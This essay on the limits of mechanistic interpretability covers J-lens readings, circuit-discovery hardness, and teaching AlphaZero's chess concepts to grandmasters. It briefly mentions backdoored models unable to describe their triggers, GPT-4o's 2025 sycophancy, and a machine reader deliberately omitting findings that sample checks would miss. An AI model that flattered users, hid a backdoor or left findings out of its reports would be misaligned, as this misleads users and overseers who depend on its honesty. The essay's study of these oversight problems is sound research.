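The J-lens has one vector for each token, so a concept without a one-token name can only appear through other tokens. "Prompt injection", the term for instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put the two together. Gurnee and colleagues have a preliminary extension for phrases. Even a list of the right words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", leaves out how they are related.

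The J-lens sometimes shows many words for one concept. When a model had read only "shark" in a list, the J-lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "submarine". After eight animals, it showed many animal names, including some that were not in the list. These names more likely reflect the general category than a stored list of individual animals. When the words in the list were unrelated, the J-lens showed only about six of those already read at a time.

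The reading may also leave out information that has a common name. When a model continued a text with lines of even length, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. Swapping the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model had used the length in both cases, but the length was in the J-space only when the model was asked for it.

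Prose descriptions can express relations and longer concepts, but they tend to replace what they can't express with something familiar. A describer that has never seen an invented word is unlikely to produce it, and may offer a common word instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also point out that a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it. Prose also loses geometry. "The month is April" identifies one point on the circle of months but omits its distances to the other eleven, which a researcher can still measure in the vectors.

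## Whether the representations could be understood in principle

Better tools may correct some of these errors, but several researchers doubt that any tool could make a large network understandable. Their arguments are easier to judge if we ask separately whether an explanation exists, whether anyone can find it, and whether a person could hold it in mind. For the network that adds numbers modulo 113, the answer to all three questions is yes. A network that has memorised the birth dates of a million made-up people also has an explanation, but it includes a list too long for anyone to remember. In another network, six neurons out of a million might be the only ones involved in some task. That explanation would be short, but finding the six neurons could take impractically long.

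### Knowing every number

Philosophers of science call a process "epistemically opaque" to someone who cannot know all the steps that matter to its result. Large networks are an unusual example, because engineers can look up any single step but no person could follow them all.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of description to locate the gap. For the addition network, the top level is the task, finding the remainder of a sum. The middle level is the algorithm, which adds angles on circles. The bottom level is the series of multiplications and additions that the computer performs. For a large language model, researchers know the bottom level completely but only fragments of the middle one.

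An exact description of a network can be too long to help us understand it. Once we fix which units of a ReLU network output zero, the network reduces to one linear formula. The small network from the beginning has two such formulas, x₁ − x₂ where the first input is larger and x₂ − x₁ where the second is. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes larger networks of this kind as surfaces stitched together from many flat pieces. A list of all the pieces would describe such a network exactly. But 60 hidden units allow up to 2⁶⁰ patterns of zeros, or about 10¹⁸, so the list could be far longer than the weights it replaces.

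In Freeborn's account, someone understands a property of a system if they have an internal model that tracks real regularities in the system and reliably predicts that property. A regularity counts as real if it describes the data more briefly than a plain list would and allows better-than-chance predictions. Freeborn developed this account to judge what networks understand about the world, but it covers any agent, including a person who studies a network. Understanding comes in degrees under this account and applies to particular properties, so a researcher may understand how a model closes quotation marks without knowing how it finds rhymes.

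Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer, so predicting the output is not enough. The two ways of computing |x₁ − x₂|, with one hidden unit or with two, always give the same output, but each faithfully explains only the network that computes it that way. They also hold that the best explanation depends on its use. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee that the model is safe.

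### The argument that no short description exists

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) compares tic-tac-toe with Go. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a similar set of rules for Go. People have long tried to distil the game into books, but with limited success, because any short list of rules leaves out many others that would improve a player's game. A network that plays Go well has to contain something equivalent to the missing rules.

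The same applies to knowledge about the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. These facts don't follow from any principle, so a system that knows them has to store them. According to Lillicrap and Kording, engineers at the time could not readily compress photograph-classifying networks below about 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed networks were unreadable. By contrast, the program that defines and trains such a network takes fewer than 100 lines. They conclude that people understand how networks learn much better than what the networks have learned. They also suggest that a good description of a trained network would let engineers write a powerful network directly, without training it.

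This argument is strong against a short description that could replace the network, but weaker against a longer explanation that people can consult in parts. Most people can understand any entry in an encyclopaedia without knowing the whole book by heart. They could understand a model in the same way, using a searchable list of the facts it stores and a short account of how it stores them.

The argument is harder to answer if a network's methods are as numerous and irregular as its facts. Freeborn expects something like this, and calls it the fractured understanding hypothesis. In his view, deep learning systems often capture real regularities, but through many fragments that each work in a limited range and use variables that don't match the natural ones for the subject. A faithful explanation of such a system would be a patchwork too. The addition network is a counterexample, since it solves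 every case with the same few waves, but a single rule completely covers its task.

*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, a 2020 review, is more hopeful about image networks. It accepts that the architecture, training objective and learning rule together form a compact description, and it also expects that researchers can find shorter descriptions of the trained networks themselves. Only certain sets of weights classify photographs well, so those sets may share properties that someone could identify. The training data, however, is hard to compress, and the review leaves open whether an account of vision would have to include all of it.

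A system can have many parts without being complex. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) includes a linear network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers are enough to describe the activity of all 5,000.

### Weather, gases and hearts

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers are looking for explanations at the wrong scale. Modern AI models, they say, are complex systems with countless weak connections between their parts, like the atmosphere or the brain. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists try to add up the contributions of single neurons.

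They also point to a conflict between detail and length. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, a billion times shorter. They say that if so short a text could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model instead. A summary would also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

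Requiring an explanation to fit in a paragraph is a severe limit, since people routinely work with explanations that fill a textbook. Some explanations also capture rare cases. Gao and colleagues used their explanation of the bracket circuit to predict mistakes on long nested lists before they had tested any. However, that was a small circuit in a specially trained model, and a rough summary of a large model could easily miss such failures.

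Hendrycks and Hiscott do recommend studying a model's insides through representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them, for example to make a model more honest. Physicists similarly describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of the position of every atom.

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the comparison with a gas works for brains, and their objection applies to networks as well. Averages describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, but each brain cell may be unique and can keep traces of its past from as far back as the animal's birth. In a network, the vectors for "April" and "October" are not interchangeable, because swapping them would put the circle of months out of order. A few high-level quantities can therefore replace the details only for behaviour in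 which the details average out.

Biology may be a better model, because the parts of living things are not interchangeable and biologists still explain how they work. Potts makes this comparison in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He argues that networks should be a good deal easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Researchers do have better access to networks, since they can record every activation and repeat any experiment exactly. That access makes an explanation easier to find, but it doesn't make the explanation shorter. People also designed only the architecture and the training program, not the algorithm that training produced.

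Biologists handle long explanations by splitting them into layers. A physiologist can describe the heart as a pump with chambers and valves, then explain how its muscle contracts, then how the proteins in a muscle cell pull on each other. Suppose every explanation covers ten parts, and each part has its own explanation. The sixth layer would then cover a million parts. The six layers would contain 111,111 explanations, but someone who wants to know about one of those million parts would have to read only six.

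Understanding a network part by part works only if a description of each part is enough for most purposes, so readers can ignore what goes on inside it. Lillicrap and Kording mention strong modularity as one feature that might make real brains easier to understand than artificial networks. The evidence that artificial networks are modular is mixed. About 200 neurons are enough for choosing between two verb forms, which suggests that some tasks are fairly separate, but the largest Gemma model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token to keep its predictions nearly intact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also warn that accurate low-level findings may be hard, or even impossible, to turn into higher-level explanations, though they think researchers can overcome this limit.

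Potts concedes that interpretability has not yet come close to making AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed this from its behaviour. Engineers fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, and as far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit. For the near term, Potts would judge a model's risks mainly by having large teams try to make it misbehave, but he would also invest in interpretability for when such tests start to fail.

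### Neurons and their combinations

The amount of reading depends on the task. GPT-2 XL, the 2019 model whose neurons GPT-4 tried to describe, has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each, or 307,200 in total. At one minute per neuron, a person could read descriptions of all of them in 5,120 hours, or a little over two and a half years at 2,000 working hours per year. A team of 30 could finish in about a month.

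Combinations are a different matter:

| What someone checks | Number | Working time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 307,200 | 2.6 years |
| Pairs | 47 billion | 393,000 years |
| Groups of three | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ | 40 billion years |

Computers are faster, but a program that spent a thousandth of a second on each pair or group of three would still need about a year and a half for the pairs and 153,000 years for the groups of three.

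Most combinations probably don't matter, so nobody would check them all. The 200 neurons for verb agreement form 19,900 pairs, which one person could check in about eight weeks. But researchers can narrow the search this way only if they already know which behaviour they want to explain and which neurons it depends on, so narrowing it doesn't remove Nanda's worry about unexpected combinations.

### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

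One of the simplest searches for a combination is for the smallest sufficient circuit, the smallest set of neurons that still gives the right output for a particular input when all the others are set to zero. In the small network with input (3, 1), that circuit is h₁ alone. Two neurons have only four subsets, but 200 neurons have about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, too many for a program to try them all.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether a cleverer search could avoid this. They proved that the problem is NP-hard for multi-layer perceptrons, which include a transformer's MLP layers. This means that no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. Other searches turned out to be easier or harder:

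| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find neurons that are strongly active on every example of a concept and on none of the counterexamples | Efficient |
| Find a sufficient circuit for one input, and one neuron it can't do without | Efficient |
| Find the smallest sufficient circuit for one input | NP-hard |
| Find the fewest neurons whose removal changes the output for one input | NP-hard |
| Find the smallest circuit that is sufficient for every input | Probably harder still |

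The problem remains hard for shallower networks. Accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one doesn't help, because no efficient algorithm can guarantee to come that close. Questions about inputs are similarly hard. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studied such questions, including which few parts of an input are enough to determine the output. Adolfi and colleagues strengthened the earlier results on this question by proving that it is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

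A network may have a short explanation even if these theorems apply to it. Its smallest circuit might contain six neurons and still take too long to find. The theorems also concern the worst case, so the hard networks may be artificial ones that ordinary training would never produce. Many NP-hard problems are hard in the worst case but can often be solved in practice. The best known is satisfiability, which asks whether a logical formula has variable values that make it true. Adolfi and colleagues show that the one-input version of the circuit problem can be translated into satisfiability, which would let researchers use existing satisfiability programs. The version for every input can't be translated efficiently in this way.

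Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks are easy cases, because existing methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that fail on new inputs. These failures give some support to that doubt, but they can also come from poor methods. Researchers also may not need the smallest circuit, since several circuits can do the same job and the network may not rely on the smallest.

Researchers can instead search efficiently for a sufficient circuit. A program can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. For GPT-2 XL, this would take at most 307,200 runs of the model per input. The resulting circuit is sufficient and includes at least one neuron whose removal would change the output, but it may also include many that do nothing. For the input (3, 1), the program might stop with both h₁ and h₂, although h₂ is unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues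 think current automated methods achieve roughly this, which would explain why the circuits they find are useful but often larger than necessary. The paper says that the hardness results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks.

### Explanatory optimism

The opposite view is that people can understand anything important a network does, given enough time and help from concise explanations, memory aids and other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, everything important for a network's behaviour is understandable to humans, and in its weak form, most of it is. They limit the principle to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which they leave for others to define.

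They offer the principle as a conjecture and give no arguments for it. They claim that mechanistic interpretability depends on at least the weak version being true, because otherwise its central aim can't be achieved. A convincing disproof should make researchers consider working on something else.

The conjecture is based on an analogy with general-purpose computers, each of which can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Perhaps human minds are general-purpose in a similar way and can grasp any explanation. But a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. With pencil and paper, at one multiplication per second, someone could run a model with eight billion parameters and produce its next token after about 250 years, without learning why that token was right. Nobody can prove or refute the conjecture until someone defines what grasping an explanation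 requires beyond carrying out its steps.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that a model relies on but that no explanation could convey to a human. Optimism would be false if such concepts existed. It would be difficult to show that a concept is alien, because people might fail to learn it only for lack of a good teacher. Success is more informative, since it shows that the concept is not alien.

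### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Chess is a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts because AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many close matches between its internal representations and human chess concepts.

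Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players don't have. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations. The researchers took the activations z⁺ along the continuation it preferred and z⁻ along a worse one, and searched for a direction v that satisfies

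v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step

while keeping the sum of the absolute values of v's coordinates as small as possible, which leaves most of them at zero. Such a direction may represent something that the better plan increases, such as the activity of a piece. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

They then kept only the directions that were both new and teachable. A direction counted as new if it contained information found in activations from AlphaZero's own games but missing from those for human games. To test whether it was teachable, they had another AI agent study example positions and checked whether it could then find the right moves in similar ones.

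Four leading grandmasters took part in the human test. They first solved puzzles for three or four concepts each, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The scores come from the 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*:

| Grandmaster | Puzzles before and after | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
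|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 each | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 12 each | 33 | 58 |
| 3 | 12 each | 25 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 each | 38 | 44 |

In total, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to the square e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where a black pawn could attack it by advancing to h6, then retreated to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the black king's defences. In one continuation, this lets White sacrifice the queen. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan for this concept in none of four puzzles before the lesson and in two of four afterwards. The lessons sometimes failed. For another concept, giving up material to gain space, a grandmaster found the right move in an early puzzle but missed AlphaZero's choice in a later one.

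The results are encouraging, but the numbers are small. The fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle, and the new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones. The players may also have learned AlphaZero's general style instead of the particular concepts. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's calculations for unrelated positions could have shown which they learned. Because the researchers had already discarded concepts that another AI agent couldn't learn, we can't tell from the experiment how many of AlphaZero's concepts humans can't learn.

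The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without names or definitions. Schut and colleagues say that the concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them, and describe one only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. The grandmasters therefore got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves without having a good name for what they had learned, although naming is usually the easiest kind of reading.

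### New words for machine concepts

If a concept has no name, people can invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, treat interpretability as a problem of communication between humans and machines whose concepts differ. They propose inventing words for machine concepts people need to learn and for human concepts people want to teach machines. Each word should be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to be precise.

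They tried this by teaching a language model two new words. One controlled the length of its responses, and the other made the responses more varied. Both experiments show that a new word can give people control over a model, but they are weaker evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts this way, because length and variety were already familiar ideas.

Existing words are sometimes enough once someone finds the right ones, as when Cammarata replaced "cats and cars" with "V shape". When they aren't, a new word is useful only if people can learn to apply it. Otherwise it is just a label for something they still don't understand. Researchers could test this much as Schut and colleagues tested chess concepts, by showing people examples of what the word means and asking them to sort new cases. If people sorted the new cases the same way the model does, they would have learned something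 about the concept, even if they couldn't define it.

### Intuition for thousands of dimensions

Many people find latent spaces mysterious because nobody can picture 4,096 dimensions. Intuition doesn't have to be a picture, however. It can also be a quick expectation that usually turns out to be right, and calculation can train that. Take a solid ball and ask how much of its volume lies in the outermost 1 per cent of its radius. In d dimensions, the share is

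1 − 0.99ᵈ

The outermost 1 per cent of a ball's radius contains 3 per cent of its volume in three dimensions, 63 per cent in 100 dimensions, and all but about one part in 10¹⁸ in 4,096 dimensions. Someone who has worked through a few such cases will expect random points in a high-dimensional ball to lie near its surface, even though they can't picture the ball. They also have to learn when to expect this, because real activations are not spread evenly through a ball.

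For many questions, a few dimensions are enough. The circle of months lies mainly in a plane. The addition network uses five circles, which take up ten dimensions, but a reader can study them one at a time because the network adds their scores together. The small examples with two or three coordinates work because dot products, rotations and projections follow the same rules in any number of dimensions.

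This approach fails when the dimensions don't separate. In Othello-GPT, a disc's colour depends on the product of two properties, so someone who looked at each property alone would miss it. A plane can still show both properties together, but no flat picture could faithfully show a rule that depended on 20 properties at once. A person could write the rule in algebra and use a computer to apply it, yet might never develop a feeling for it. The grandmasters' example suggests that people might learn such a rule by practising on many examples with feedback until the right answer comes without calculation. But the grandmasters already had unusually deep experience of chess, and people who study latent spaces have nothing comparable to start from.

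### When machines do the reading

AI models already write most descriptions of neurons, and they may come to do much of the remaining work. Lillicrap and Kording raise the possibility that humans can never understand a network trained on a complex task, while superhuman AI could. An AI's speed would help it with the 47 billion pairs, but the hardness results would still hold because they apply to any algorithm, whether a human or an AI runs it.

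The value of such a reader depends on whether it explains its answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a prediction without an explanation to a prophecy from an oracle, which we can believe only because the oracle has been right before or because we know something about how it works. An explanation gives people reasons they can examine. If a machine reports that a model is safe without giving reasons, people who rely on the report have to trust the machine as well as the model. But they can understand and test a report that the model closes strings by copying a signal from the opening quotation mark.

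Testing a proposed circuit is often much easier than finding one. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit may take impossibly long, but if a machine proposes 200 neurons for one input, a researcher can run the model once with only those neurons and see whether the output stays the same. The researcher has no such quick way to confirm that no smaller circuit would suffice, or that this one works for every possible input.

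People can also check samples. Suppose a machine has described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and a researcher tests 300 of the descriptions at random. If all 300 are correct, the researcher can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the descriptions are wrong. At one minute each, testing the sample takes five hours, while testing every description would take 5,120. But if the only wrong description is of the most important neuron, the sample has about a one in 1,000 chance of including it. Random checks measure how reliable a machine reader is on average, but they are unlikely to catch a rare mistake or a deliberate omission.

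Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that people could end up in a world built on knowledge no human understands. They hope explanations from machines will prevent this by letting people learn what the machines have learned. The grandmasters' scores show a little of this learning, under favourable conditions. The grandmasters were experts, the lesson was short, and they could check their answer to every puzzle. In subjects where nobody can check the answer, people would find it much harder to tell whether they had learned something true from the machine or something that only sounded convincing.
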